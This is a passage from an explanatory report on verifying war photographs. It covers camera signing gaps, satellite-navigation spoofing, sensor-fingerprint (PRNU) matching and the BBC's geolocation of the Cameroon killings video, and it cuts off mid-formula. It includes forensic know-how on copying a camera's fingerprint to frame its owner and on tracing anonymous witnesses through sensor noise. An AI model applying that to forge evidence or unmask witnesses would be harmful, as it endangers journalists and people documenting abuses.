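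It is less clear what Apple does about recapture. Gregory points out that Apple doesn't say in its paper whether the fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, a check that specialist capture apps have included for some time. InfoQ reports that developers raised the same objection. As Apple describes it, the analysis checks whether the readings behave like those of an Apple sensor (a method related to the sensor noise analysis that links pictures to cameras), and a photograph of a screen also comes from an Apple sensor. Apple may also look for signs of a screen without saying so, to avoid alerting forgers. An analyst who obtains the digital negative may have a better chance of finding such signs, because the phone hasn't smoothed the fine detail.

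Until Apple clarifies this, recapture is the biggest gap in its time guarantee. The window shows when the photograph was taken, so a photograph of an old print gets a new date. If somebody photographed a print of the "Highway of Death" with an iPhone 18 Pro and the recapture went undetected, Apple's signature would support a date in 2026 for wreckage from 1991. That would mislead more people than an old image with no metadata.

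### Staged scenes

A depth check can't detect a staged scene, because actors and wrecked cars are three-dimensional. In the staged March 2023 video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers harassing a Russian-speaking woman, the people and the road were real. If the makers had used a signing camera with a depth check, it would have confirmed that the subject was real and the time was correct.

Both companies' wording leaves room for misunderstanding. Sony states in a footnote that Camera Verify doesn't check whether a photograph shows what somebody claims it shows. Apple calls one of its three requirements "semantic authenticity", meaning that the image faithfully shows what the sensor captured, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the event was genuine. Rechsteiner says more plainly that a reference image gives no information about what really happened in front of the lens.

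Signing at the sensor makes forgery harder. An AI image takes one typed sentence, but a staged scene needs people, uniforms, a location and everyone's silence afterwards. That would deter many of the people who post false war pictures for attention or money, but it would deter a government much less, since it already has soldiers and vehicles.

Location matters more than time here. Bellingcat exposed the 2023 video by working out where it was filmed, so its makers would have had good reason to leave out the coordinates. Under a system like Apple's or Sony's, which omits location for everyone, the missing coordinates would not have seemed suspicious.

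## Satellite navigation interference in war zones

If Apple and Sony signed coordinates, the signature would preserve whatever position the device supplied, and in several war zones that position has often been wrong. In the summer of 2024, an AFP journalist in Jerusalem found that her location appeared as Cairo, about 400 kilometres away. AFP journalists in Cyprus appeared to be at Beirut airport, according to the agency's report in Arab News. A camera that signed coordinates would have attached a valid signature to an Egyptian location for any picture taken by the journalist in Jerusalem. Checking the file would not have revealed the error, because nobody had altered it.

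### Why a receiver can accept a false signal

A receiver works out its position and the time from satellites orbiting about 20,200 kilometres up, whose signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own background noise. The design of the open civilian signals is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, and most of these signals carry no proof of where they came from.

A transmitter on the ground is much closer than the satellites and can easily overpower their signals. Jamming drowns the signals out, so the receiver can't calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, from which the receiver calculates a false position, a false time or both. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), by a working group convened by the aviation advisory body OPSGROUP, attributes almost all the spoofing that airliners encounter to military units, which use it against drones and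 guided weapons. The group found no evidence that anyone was targeting civil aircraft. Interference with journalists' phones is probably unintentional too.

### False positions from the Baltic to the Gulf

The best figures come from aviation, because airliners constantly broadcast the position their receivers calculate. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, counts about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate doubled, from 28 losses per thousand flights in 2021 to 57 in 2025. AIN's *EASA and IATA Unveil Four-point Plan To Combat Increasing GNSS Interference* (2025) gives a 220% rise in the number of events between 2021 and 2024, but part of that increase probably comes from IATA collecting data on more flights. OPSGROUP's working group put the number of flights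 affected by spoofing alone at 41,000 in the month to 15 August 2024. The daily number had grown from about 300 in January to about 1,500.

In the eastern Mediterranean, the false position was often an airport. Aircraft near Cyprus mostly appeared at Beirut airport until about 24 August 2024, when most began to appear at Queen Alia airport near Amman, Jordan. Phones followed much the same pattern. In July, phones across the region were placing their users at Beirut airport or in Cairo. The head of Lebanon's taxi drivers' union said the problem affected 80% of its drivers (Los Angeles Times, *Israel’s ‘GPS spoofing’ tricks missiles, but also commercial airplanes, dating apps*, 2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reported that by October, phones and tablets in and around Beirut were showing positions in Jordan. An investigator who finds Queen Alia's coordinates in a photograph of a Beirut street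 from that autumn should therefore suspect interference before forgery.

Ships off the Gaza coast appeared at the same Jordanian airport that winter. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software flagged a ship if its reported position was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or lay more than five kilometres from where its previous course should have taken it. They found 31 zones where many ships' reported positions jumped at once, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22, and 13 of these matched independent reports. The Black Sea had the most sustained interference, affecting 902 to 2,297 ships depending on how strictly they counted. The cruise ship *Astoria Grande* appeared to sail in circles off Sochi.

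Raymaker and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, partly because they ignored errors under five kilometres. Small errors may be more dangerous for photographs. A location that puts a ship at an airport is obviously wrong, but an error of four kilometres could place a shelled house in the next village, on the other side of the front line.

Further north, spoofed aircraft over the western Black Sea mostly appeared to be at Simferopol in occupied Crimea, and those over the Baltic states typically appeared to be at Smolensk in Russia. In August 2024 Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig that Russian forces were using for spoofing, and OPSGROUP's working group reports that spoofing around the Black Sea then fell significantly. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the false tracks around Smolensk moved at about 200 kilometres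 an hour. This is close to the cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone and much slower than an airliner, which supports the view that drones are the target. The paper also dates the start of regular spoofing around Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to November 2024.

The interference has continued. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio that had to break off its approach and climb before landing from another direction. During the Gulf crisis of June 2025, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) warned shipping of persistently high interference in the region. After the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, Lloyd's List counted 655 cargo ships with disrupted positions in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships off the United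 Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz.

Interference maps based on airliners' broadcasts are least complete where investigators most need them. Lo and colleagues detected no spoofing on the India–Pakistan border in late April and early May 2025, during air combat between the two countries, probably because airliners were avoiding the area. Airliners have not flown over Ukraine since February 2022, so the maps show little of the interference at the front. Elsewhere the maps can exaggerate interference on the ground, since an aircraft at 10,000 metres receives transmissions from much further away than a phone in a street. If a map shows interference on the day a photograph was taken, that is a reason to doubt the photograph's coordinates, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

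### What interference leaves in the metadata

Jamming often leaves pictures with no coordinates, but it can mislead an investigator if the device records an old position instead. An airport source told L'Orient Today that a jammed signal freezes and stops responding, and the location is then lost. If a phone attaches its last known position to new pictures, photographs taken in a jammed town may carry coordinates from an hour earlier, when the photographer was still on the road. EXIF has a field for the satellite time of a position, and if the device fills it in, an investigator can see that the position is older than the picture.

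Spoofing leaves complete but false coordinates that look genuine. IATA (2025) counted 25,756 airline reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing between January 2023 and September 2024. Spoofing probably makes up a larger share of incidents than of reports, because crews notice jamming at once but may not notice a false position for some time. A photographer who isn't looking at a map is even less likely to notice.

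False positions can also outlast the interference. IATA found that aircraft receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. OPSGROUP's working group warns that a receiver may store false satellite data and give wrong positions hours later, even after it seems to have recovered. Many phones fetch satellite data over the mobile network instead, so they may recover sooner, but a picture taken just outside a spoofed area can still have a false location.

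Spoofing can also disturb clocks, because receivers calculate time and place together. Crews flying near Baghdad in September 2023 reported aircraft clocks showing the wrong time. In The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024), Ken Munro, founder of the security firm Pen Test Partners, says GPS is really "a source of time". Phones are vulnerable too. At a 2017 navigation conference in Portland, Oregon, many phones within about ten metres of a signal simulator showed the wrong date or time after somebody failed to shut it down properly.

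For photographs, satellite interference matters most with cameras that set their clocks from satellites and with the eyeWitness app, which takes its time from GPS. A phone with a working connection is less vulnerable, and Apple's time window doesn't depend on satellite signals.

### Interference, location software and editing

A photograph's coordinates can be false because of interference, because software on the phone supplied false ones, or because someone edited the file. A digital signature made at capture reveals only later edits to the file.

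| Cause | Whose position is wrong | Does a capture-time signature catch it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Potentially everyone's in the area | No, the device signs the false position | Other devices nearby, phone masts and Wi-Fi networks |
| Location software | One device's | No, unless the signing app checks for it | A warning from the operating system, phone masts and Wi-Fi networks |
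| Later editing | One file's | Yes, if the signature covers the coordinates | The original file |

The condition in the last row matters, because the signature on the Pixel 10's photographs did not cover their coordinates.

Android lets software supply an invented position, known as a mock location, which developers use to test their apps. Other apps may then receive that position as though it came from satellites. Android marks such positions with a flag, so a camera app could refuse to sign them or add a warning to the signed record. The flag is only as reliable as the phone's operating system, so it helps that Google checks a Pixel's software before certifying its signing key.

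Comparing devices can help distinguish interference from deliberate falsification. The *Hyperion*, an oil tanker under sanctions, appeared at inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported nothing unusual. Raymaker and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably falsifying its position. Off Gaza, by contrast, the reported positions of dozens of unconnected ships jumped to the same airport. An investigator can compare the location data in photographs in the same way. If several strangers' phones were wrong in the same way at the same hour, interference is the natural explanation, but a single wrong phone proves little without others from the same street to compare it with.

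### Defences on the phone

Phones have most of the sensors they would need to detect spoofing but make little use of them. In *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on smartphones and found that Android has no built-in defence. One team whose work they discuss initially found three phones fairly resistant. These picked up the false signals but usually didn't use them to calculate their position, perhaps because they also had genuine signals on a second frequency and a position from the mobile network. When the team tested 18 phones under more difficult conditions, the phones were much more likely to report the false position.

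The simplest defence is to compare the satellite position with one worked out from phone masts and Wi-Fi. GNSSAlarm, an experimental Android app from the University of Colorado Boulder, treats a difference of more than 200 metres as a sign of spoofing. It also checks for a two-second gap between satellite time and the phone's own time, the mock-location flag and unusual signal strength. The 200-metre threshold has to be that wide because network positions are imprecise, so the comparison would miss a false position a few doors away. In a town without power or a mobile network, the app may have no network position to compare.

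A phone's motion sensors work without a network and can be used to check its satellite position. If that position races across a city while the phone is lying still, the position is wrong. In one experiment with three phones, this method reliably detected strong false signals, but it was less reliable where buildings reflected or weakened the genuine ones. Because the sensors measure only movement, a few seconds of their data would probably show nothing unusual if the false position was already steady before the photographer opened her camera.

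When a receiver uses several satellite systems or frequencies, anyone sending false signals has to imitate more of them. Many receivers lack this protection. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) reports that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal. Phones often receive a second frequency, but many rely on the first to find it, so false signals on the first can still mislead them. Researchers who studied real spoofing in Haifa found that their own chip, which finds the second frequency independently, stayed accurate when phones did not. OPSGROUP's working group expects such advantages to be short-lived because the operators of military equipment can adapt.

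None of the methods Argo and colleagues reviewed lets a phone recover its true position. Some can identify which signals are false, but an app usually has no control over how the phone's chip calculates its position. A signing app could still record the evidence for a position as well as the coordinates. Android has given apps access to raw satellite measurements since 2016, and eyeWitness already records nearby masts and Wi-Fi networks. If the app signed this data too, an investigator could later check it against the coordinates.

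### Galileo's authenticated signal

The European Union has started to address the underlying weakness that open signals carry no proof of origin. Its Galileo satellites now broadcast authentication data with the ordinary navigation message, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* gives 24 July 2025 as the date the service became operational. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, describes it as the first such service available worldwide on an open signal.

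Each satellite sends a short code calculated from its message with a secret key, and reveals the key only later. A receiver stores the message and code, then uses the key to check that they match. By then it is too late to forge a message with the key, provided that the receiver's clock is already roughly right. The check would therefore be unreliable on a camera set to the wrong date until its clock was corrected.

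Galileo's message authentication system, OSNMA, confirms that a navigation message came from Galileo unaltered. It doesn't authenticate the distance measurement, which the receiver calculates from the signal's travel time and uses to find its position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a planned service that would authenticate this measurement, but on the E6 frequency, which dual-frequency phones generally don't use. Authentication doesn't help against jamming either, because a jammed receiver can't pick up the signal it needs to check.

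Phones seem not to use OSNMA yet. Argo and colleagues (October 2026) list full authentication of navigation messages among the techniques that don't work on phones. One obstacle is that the authentication data is part of the broadcast message, which many phone chips don't read because they get the satellites' orbits over the network. No maker of signing cameras appears to have announced support either. In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026), EUSPA was still encouraging receiver manufacturers to adopt the service and planned to add authentication for GPS data, which would help devices that rely mainly on GPS. Even a phone that authenticated every satellite could sign a false position if software on the phone replaced the receiver's result before the camera app got it.

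## Sensor fingerprints: linking a photograph to a camera and estimating its age

Fake satellite signals or software that fakes location can change a phone's coordinates before an app signs them. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern in the pixels that does not depend on a clock or satellite receiver. This pattern remains when social networks strip the metadata, though shrinking and resaving the picture weaken it.

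The pattern exists because tiny flaws in the silicon make each pixel record slightly too much or too little light in every picture the camera takes. Specialists call this photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. In 2006, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, then at Binghamton University in New York State, proposed using it as a fingerprint for the sensor and tested the idea on nine consumer cameras.

### How an analyst matches a picture to a camera

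The standard model of a digital photograph is

$$I = I_0 + I_0 K + \Theta$$

where $I$ is the recorded picture, $I_0$ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, $K$ is the fingerprint (one small number for each pixel) and $\Theta$ is all the other noise. Suppose a pixel is 1% too sensitive. Where it should record a brightness of 200, it records 202. If random noise typically shifts the value by 4 in either direction, nobody can see the extra 2 in a single picture. Over 50 pictures, the random part averages out to about 0.6 and the extra 2 stands out.

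The analyst doesn't have the perfect picture, so she approximates it by running a noise-removing filter $F$ over the photograph. Subtracting the result leaves the noise, $W = I - F(I)$. She does this for many pictures from the same camera and combines them:

$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

Bright pixels get more weight in this estimate because the fingerprint is stronger where more light reaches the sensor. Pictures of evenly lit blank surfaces make the best references, since details of a scene tend to leak into the noise. Recent studies use between 20 and 35 pictures per camera.

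To test a disputed photograph, she compares its noise with the noise it should contain if this camera took it. If the two patterns come from the same sensor, their small highs and lows coincide, and the agreement adds up over millions of pixels. Otherwise it mostly cancels out. She then slides one pattern across the other and repeats the comparison at each position. A true match gives a sharp peak only where the patterns line up. The usual score, the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), compares the square of the correlation $\rho$ at the peak with its average square elsewhere:

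$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho_{\text{peak}}^2}{\operatorname{mean}\left(\rho_{\text{elsewhere}}^2\right)}$$

Analysts commonly report a match when the score exceeds 60, meaning the peak is nearly eight times the typical correlation elsewhere. A lower threshold would catch more true matches but also produce more false ones.

Examiners need something to compare the photograph with. Jessica Fridrich told Binghamton University that the technique is for cases where they have the camera itself or several pictures it took.

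### Error rates, then and now

Nine cameras were too few to show how often a photograph matches the wrong camera by chance. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested over a million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, the test identified the right camera 97.6% of the time and matched a wrong one about once in 100,000 comparisons.

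That false-match rate is low enough for testing one suspect's camera, but less suitable for searching a large database. Comparing one photograph with the fingerprints of a million cameras would produce about ten false matches on average.

Modern phones merge several exposures and sharpen, blur and smooth images. If every phone of one model adds the same traces, two phones can seem to share a fingerprint. In *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) repeated the Flickr approach with more than 33,000 images from 45 smartphone models and 25 camera models. They built a fingerprint for each user and compared it with images from other users of the same model. At the threshold of 60, Samsung's Galaxy S10 gave false matches in 18.1% of comparisons at its 12-megapixel setting, around 18,000 times the 2009 rate. The figure was 28.6% for Huawei's P20 Pro and 8.5%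 for the iPhone 11 Pro, but zero for several other phones.

Dedicated cameras did no better as a group. Photographs from Fujifilm's X-T30 were matched to the wrong camera 99.2% of the time, and the serial numbers in the files proved that the cameras were different. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because wrong cameras often scored well above the right camera's typical score.

Iuliani and colleagues compared devices only with others of the same model. This is the hardest test, but a realistic one in a war, where many people in a town or soldiers in a unit may carry the same cheap phone.

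### What phone software adds to the noise

Researchers have since traced some of the false matches to particular features, including Apple's portrait mode, which blurs the background and then adds artificial noise so that the blur looks natural. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, show that this noise comes from a pattern fixed for a given iPhone model and iOS version. They reproduced the false matches among three iPhone 11 Pro owners in the Flickr study and attributed them to portrait mode. The sharp parts of a portrait keep the sensor's own fingerprint, so ignoring the blurred parts greatly reduces the errors.

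In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), Vázquez-Padín and two colleagues found that the global versions of the Galaxy S9 and S10, which have a different chip from those sold in the United States, all add the same diagonal pattern to photographs. The test therefore can't distinguish between individual phones, or even between these models. Iuliani and colleagues had tested only the American versions, so their error rates don't apply to the global ones, which photographers in Ukraine or Gaza are more likely to own.

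Fingerprints made from raw images, which skip most of the phone's processing, gave no false matches on the affected Galaxy S phones at the usual threshold. But an investigator must have the phone to take raw images, and Samsung's mid-range Galaxy A phones can't save them. One of those phones, the Galaxy A56 from 2025, still adds a shared pattern.

The most recent test is somewhat encouraging. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) collected 40 pictures from each of 30 phones, using half to build each phone's fingerprint and half to test it. They compared only phones with the same software version. They corrected each score by subtracting the same picture's average score against the other phones, which removes much of what the phones have in common. The table shows some of their results with the threshold set so that 5% of wrong phones match.

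| Phone | Standard threshold needed | Right phone recognised, standard score | Right phone recognised, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 314 | 13.8% | 90.0% |

The individual fingerprint therefore survives even on the newest phones, although the conventional threshold of 60 is nearly useless for them. Loison and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score is not ready for real cases. A 5% error rate is far too high for a court, and no group had more than six phones. The score also assumes that the right phone is among the candidates. When it is, its high score lowers those of the wrong phones, which makes the method look better than it would in an investigation where the photographer is unknown and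 nobody has the phone.

### AI-generated images and copied fingerprints

AI-generated images lack the traces a physical sensor leaves and have patterns of their own. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) presents a detector based on these differences. But a missing fingerprint can't prove that an image is AI-generated, because a phone's processing can hide the fingerprint in a real photograph.

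Ordinary AI inpainting, in which a program fills in part of a photograph, destroys the camera's fingerprint across the whole picture, according to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026). Removing a speck of dust this way might leave a picture that no longer matches the camera that took it. The paper also shows that the background keeps its fingerprint if its original pixels remain in place. A match for the whole frame therefore doesn't guarantee that every part is genuine, and an analyst should test the disputed part separately.

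A camera's fingerprint can also appear in a picture it did not take. In 2010, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen warned in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* that someone could estimate a camera's fingerprint from its owner's pictures and add it to a picture from another camera to frame the owner. Many photographers post enough pictures publicly to make this possible.

Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, measured how well the attack works and how well an existing defence detects it. Geradts works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which makes sensor-fingerprint software for police forces. In 100 simulated trials, the forged pictures reached the threshold of 60 without any visible change, so an examiner who relied on the score alone would have attributed every one to the wrong camera.

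The defence, called the triangle test, works because a fingerprint estimated from a handful of photographs also contains remnants of those photographs' own noise. A forged picture therefore resembles those photographs more closely than a genuine picture from the same camera would. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent pictures, the test caught every forgery, and at 1% it caught 99 in 100. A textbook cut-off chosen without comparison pictures wrongly flagged 13% of innocent pictures.

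These figures come from small, simulated images, and Geradts warns against using the thresholds in casework. The examiner also needs the photographs that the forger used, or a collection that includes them, and these may be hard to obtain if the owner has since deleted an account. Machine learning makes detection harder. *SpoC* (2019) describes a neural network that adds the traces of a real camera model to synthetic images and fools the programs that identify cameras. The network imitates a camera model rather than one particular camera, but Geradts expects learned forgeries to weaken the link that the triangle test relies on. Geradts also considers it an unsolved problem to build a detector for them that a court could follow.

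In a war, a government could use a copied fingerprint to attribute a faked atrocity picture to a real journalist. It could also easily dismiss a genuine match as a copy.

### What a match establishes

A match that survives these objections shows that one particular sensor took the picture. It doesn't show when or where the picture was taken, who was holding the camera, or whether the caption is true. If a photographer took pictures in Gaza in 2014 and somebody reposted one as Sana'a in 2015, it would still match her camera.

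A recaptured screen or print passes as well, with the pattern of the camera that photographed it.

A fingerprint test could, however, expose some misleading pictures that pass a signature check. The Nikon Z6 III, for example, signed a picture whose visible content came entirely from another camera. A fingerprint test would probably have shown that the Nikon's sensor contributed little or nothing to the picture. Apple runs a related check privately on the raw data of its reference images.

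Matching footage to a camera's sensor fingerprint could also help identify perpetrators. The arrest warrants for al-Werfalli relied on videos of separate killings, and if investigators had seized a phone, they could have tested whether it recorded them. The test is harder to apply to video than to still photographs because many phones steady their footage by shifting the frame, which moves the fingerprint pattern out of alignment. The test fails unless the analyst corrects for this.

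No published conflict or human rights investigation seems to have used sensor fingerprints. The documented uses are in criminal cases, often involving child sexual exploitation. Iuliani and colleagues cite a 2011 American federal prosecution, *United States v. Railey*. Police in such cases often have the suspect's camera and its original files, while war crimes investigators more often have only a compressed copy from a social network.

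### Estimating age from defective pixels

The fingerprint should not change as a camera ages, so it can't date a picture. But sensors also develop permanent defects, which accumulate steadily. Most are "hot pixels", which produce a signal of their own even in darkness.

Fridrich and Goljan introduced the first method for dating pictures from sensor defects, according to *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (2024). Suppose an analyst has many photographs from one camera with dates she trusts, and they show that one pixel failed in March 2021, a second in August 2022 and a third in February 2024. If a disputed picture shows the first two defects but not the third, the camera probably took it between August 2022 and February 2024. An Apple reference image also gives a time window, but this method doesn't require anyone to switch on a feature beforehand.

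Sensor defects usually date a photograph only to within a wide range. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025), a review of the field, reports one measured rate of 0.035 new defects a month per megapixel. At that rate, a 12-megapixel camera would gain one about every two and a half months. This could show that a picture came from an earlier war, but not whether someone took it before or after an air strike on a given afternoon.

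A formula in the review implies that halving the pixel size on a modern sensor raises the number of new defects per square millimetre about eightfold. Photographs from phones, which have small pixels, should therefore be easier to date. Jöchl and Uhl tested the formula on eight cameras over about 17 months, and their results only partly agreed with it. Many cameras also hide defects by filling in values from neighbouring pixels, which is probably why two of the eight showed no new defects at a high sensitivity setting.

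The analyst also needs reliably dated pictures from the same camera, and if she had those, she would probably have access to the photographer too. Jöchl and Uhl suggest using the camera itself to take calibration pictures with the shutter closed, which reveal the sensor's defects. This would show the order in which disputed pictures were taken, but not their dates. The method also doesn't help with recapture, because the defects date only the new photograph of the old print.

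Some researchers have trained neural networks to date pictures without first listing the sensor defects. *Content Bias in Deep Learning Image Age Approximation* (2023) reports that these networks most likely rely more on the scene and the light than on the sensor's ageing. Pictures from one period tend to look alike, so if all the training photographs from one month show snow, a network can learn to recognise snow and still score well on other pictures from that month. Jöchl and Uhl then re-examined a method whose developers believed that it used sensor defects, and found that it was probably exploiting image content too.

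This error would be particularly harmful for war photographs. A network trained on one photographer's pictures of a shelled town might learn to associate ruins with later dates. It would then assign a late date to any picture of ruins, even though the dispute is often about when the damage occurred.

### Linking an anonymous photograph to its maker

Matching a photograph to a camera could help convict a perpetrator, but it can also identify a witness. Suppose a woman in an occupied town photographs soldiers beating a prisoner, deletes the coordinates and publishes the picture anonymously. If she has also posted holiday photographs under her own name from the same phone, anyone can compare the sensor noise in the two sets of pictures. The people looking for her need neither her phone nor any metadata, and Binghamton University publishes software for the method, *Camera Fingerprint*.

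Google's one-time certificates for Pixel photographs and Apple's shared signature help to protect a photographer's identity, but they don't hide the sensor's fingerprint, because it is in the pixels. Apple's servers develop a reference image with as little processing as possible, and the Samsung results suggest that less processing leaves a clearer fingerprint. If so, the reference image, which has the best proof of authenticity, may also be the easiest to trace to a camera.

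The high error rates on modern phones protect her only a little. An occupying army may not need as much certainty as a court does, and a false match could send soldiers to a neighbour who owns the same phone model. Matching may also improve. *PRNU-Bench* (2025) presents a trained model that can compare pictures with fingerprints from cameras that were not in its training data.

An organisation that collects fingerprints from its photographers to check later submissions would have to guard those fingerprints as carefully as the original photographs. *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (2020) shows that a stored fingerprint reveals information about the photographs used to build it, and that somebody who obtains it may be able to tell whether a given picture was among them.

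Researchers have published ways to suppress the pattern, and Geradts includes one in his software. A photographer who suppresses it before publishing a picture should keep the original somewhere safe, because an expert may later need it to show that her camera took the picture.

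## The Cameroon killings video: place and date from terrain, buildings and shadows

An analyst can use a sensor fingerprint only with the camera or other pictures from it. Investigators had neither in July 2018, when a video spread on social media showing men in uniform killing two women and two young children. The men lead the victims down a dirt track, blindfold them and shoot them. One of the children is a baby tied to its mother's back. A soldier filmed the video, and investigators had no camera metadata.

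The video went viral on 10 July, and people argued over whether it came from Mali or Cameroon. On 12 July Cameroon's communications minister dismissed it as "fake news". BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children* reports that the government's spokesman said the film was shot in Mali and the uniforms were not the ones soldiers wore in that part of Cameroon. He also disputed the guns. Outsiders could check these claims about place and equipment.

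Amnesty International replied the same day with *Cameroon* (2018), which placed the scene in the Mayo Tsanaga area of the Far North region because the terraced fields, the rocks and a low shrub known locally as "tchaski" all occur there. Amnesty's analysts thought the weapons and uniforms pointed to the Cameroonian army, and noted that the man filming called two of the soldiers "Cobra" and "Tchotcho". They could not yet say when the killings had happened.

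### From a ridge line to a spot on a path

BBC Africa Eye, then a new investigative unit, worked on the video for three months with freelance investigators, including Benjamin Strick, who helped in his spare time. They began with the mountains in the background. A source in Cameroon thought the ridge looked like one in the far north, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2018), and Poynter (2018) describes a tip to look near Zelevet, a small town close to the Nigerian border. The team then compared the ridge with the terrain in Google Earth, which lays satellite pictures over a three-dimensional model of the ground and can show the skyline from any point.

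A skyline identifies a place well because its shape depends on where the viewer stands. If the viewer moves 100 metres sideways, a peak two kilometres away shifts by about 2.9° against the sky, while one behind it, ten kilometres away, shifts by only 0.6°. The gap between them changes by more than four times the width of the full moon. A position from which several peaks line up as they do in the footage is therefore unlikely to be far wrong, although the mountains alone might only narrow the location to a strip of ground.

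The team narrowed the strip to a spot by slowing the video down and matching nearer features to satellite images: a kink in the path, the buildings beside it and individual trees. *How to get started with open-source investigations*, an interview with the BBC team on Journalism.co.uk, puts the spot just outside the village of Krawa Mafa. Strick said in GIJN's *10 Tips for Using Geolocation and Open Source Data to Fuel Investigations* that they wanted to match every tree they could find, so that they could tell sceptics, "Try and disprove that one." The tip from Cameroon had told them where to look, but the conclusion didn't depend on trusting the source, because anyone could repeat the comparison.

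### Buildings that come and go

Once the team knew the location, it could compare the video with satellite images of the site from different dates. A building in the video has walls that had not yet been built in an image from November 2014, so the killings happened after that.

Another building set the latest possible date for the video. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the building was demolished after February 2016. Taken literally, that would allow the spring of 2016 as well as the spring of 2015. The team's conclusion of 2015 follows only if the building was already gone by February 2016, which is probably what the sentence means.

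Like Apple's time tokens, this method sets limits on the date, but the limits depend on when a satellite happened to photograph the village in clear weather. Here they were more than a year apart. An investigator also has to be sure she is looking at the same building. A roof can hide walls from above, and people in a war zone may pull a house down and rebuild it on the same plot.

The team got the year from the buildings and narrowed the date using the soldiers' shadows. The shadows showed the angle and direction of the sun, which gave a window from 20 March to 5 April 2015. GIJN reports that this angle occurs only "in certain years", which is misleading because the sun follows almost the same path every year.

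### The soldiers and the court

The team used other evidence to identify the men. It identified a rifle as a Serbian Zastava M21, which some Cameroonian units carry. It also found photographs of the same uniforms that soldiers had posted on Facebook from within five kilometres of the site. Amnesty had identified a Galil, a similar-looking Israeli design, but was probably describing the same gun. Either identification contradicted the government, so the disagreement did no harm, but it shows that experts can misname an object in a blurred frame.

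The government had changed its position before the BBC published anything. On 10 August, as a second video of killings by soldiers emerged, it announced seven arrests, according to Amnesty International's *Digitally dissecting atrocities* (2018). The BBC's film, *Anatomy of a Killing*, followed on 24 September and named three of the gunmen. All three were on the government's list of arrested men, and Poynter reports that the team checked its findings against that list, so the two identifications were not entirely independent. The BBC later added to the film's web page (BBC News, *Cameroon*) that the minister had finally acknowledged that Cameroonian soldiers did the killing. The Pentagon, which was supporting Cameroon's army, told The Intercept (2018) that it still could not confirm that the video was authentic.

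A military court in Yaoundé, the capital, tried the seven behind closed doors from August 2019. On 17 August 2020 it convicted five and acquitted two, finding that they had watched while others killed. On 21 September it sentenced the three men the BBC had named to ten years for murder, and their captain to ten years for complicity. The private who filmed the killings got two years for violating orders, according to StopBlaBlaCam's *Zeleved summary execution* (2020), a report on a Cameroonian news site. The soldiers had told investigators that the captain ordered the killings. The captain said he had told them to hand the women and children to the police, a lawyer in the case told AFP in *Cameroon troops jailed 10 years for murder of four civilians* (2020). The captain's lawyer announced an appeal.

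Nobody outside the court knows what part the video analysis played in the verdict. A lawyer who had seen the case file told Human Rights Watch (2020), "We have no idea as to what guided the judges on this verdict." The ridge line and the shadows could settle only the place and the season, not who gave the order, which was the main dispute among the accused. That question often goes unanswered. After a later trial over killings by soldiers at Ngarbuh, in another region, Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that prosecutors had not pursued evidence of who planned them.

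### How a shadow gives a date

The sun's position in the sky has two parts. Its elevation $h$ is its angle above the horizon, and its azimuth $A$ is its compass direction, measured clockwise from north. On level ground, an upright object and its shadow give the elevation:

$$\tan h = \frac{\text{object height}}{\text{shadow length}}$$

The shadow points directly away from the sun, so its direction gives the sun's azimuth if something in the picture, such as a path, can be matched to a map to show which way is north.

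The date comes from the sun's declination $\delta$, the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It moves from 23.4° south in December to 23.4° north in June and back. For an observer at latitude $\varphi$,

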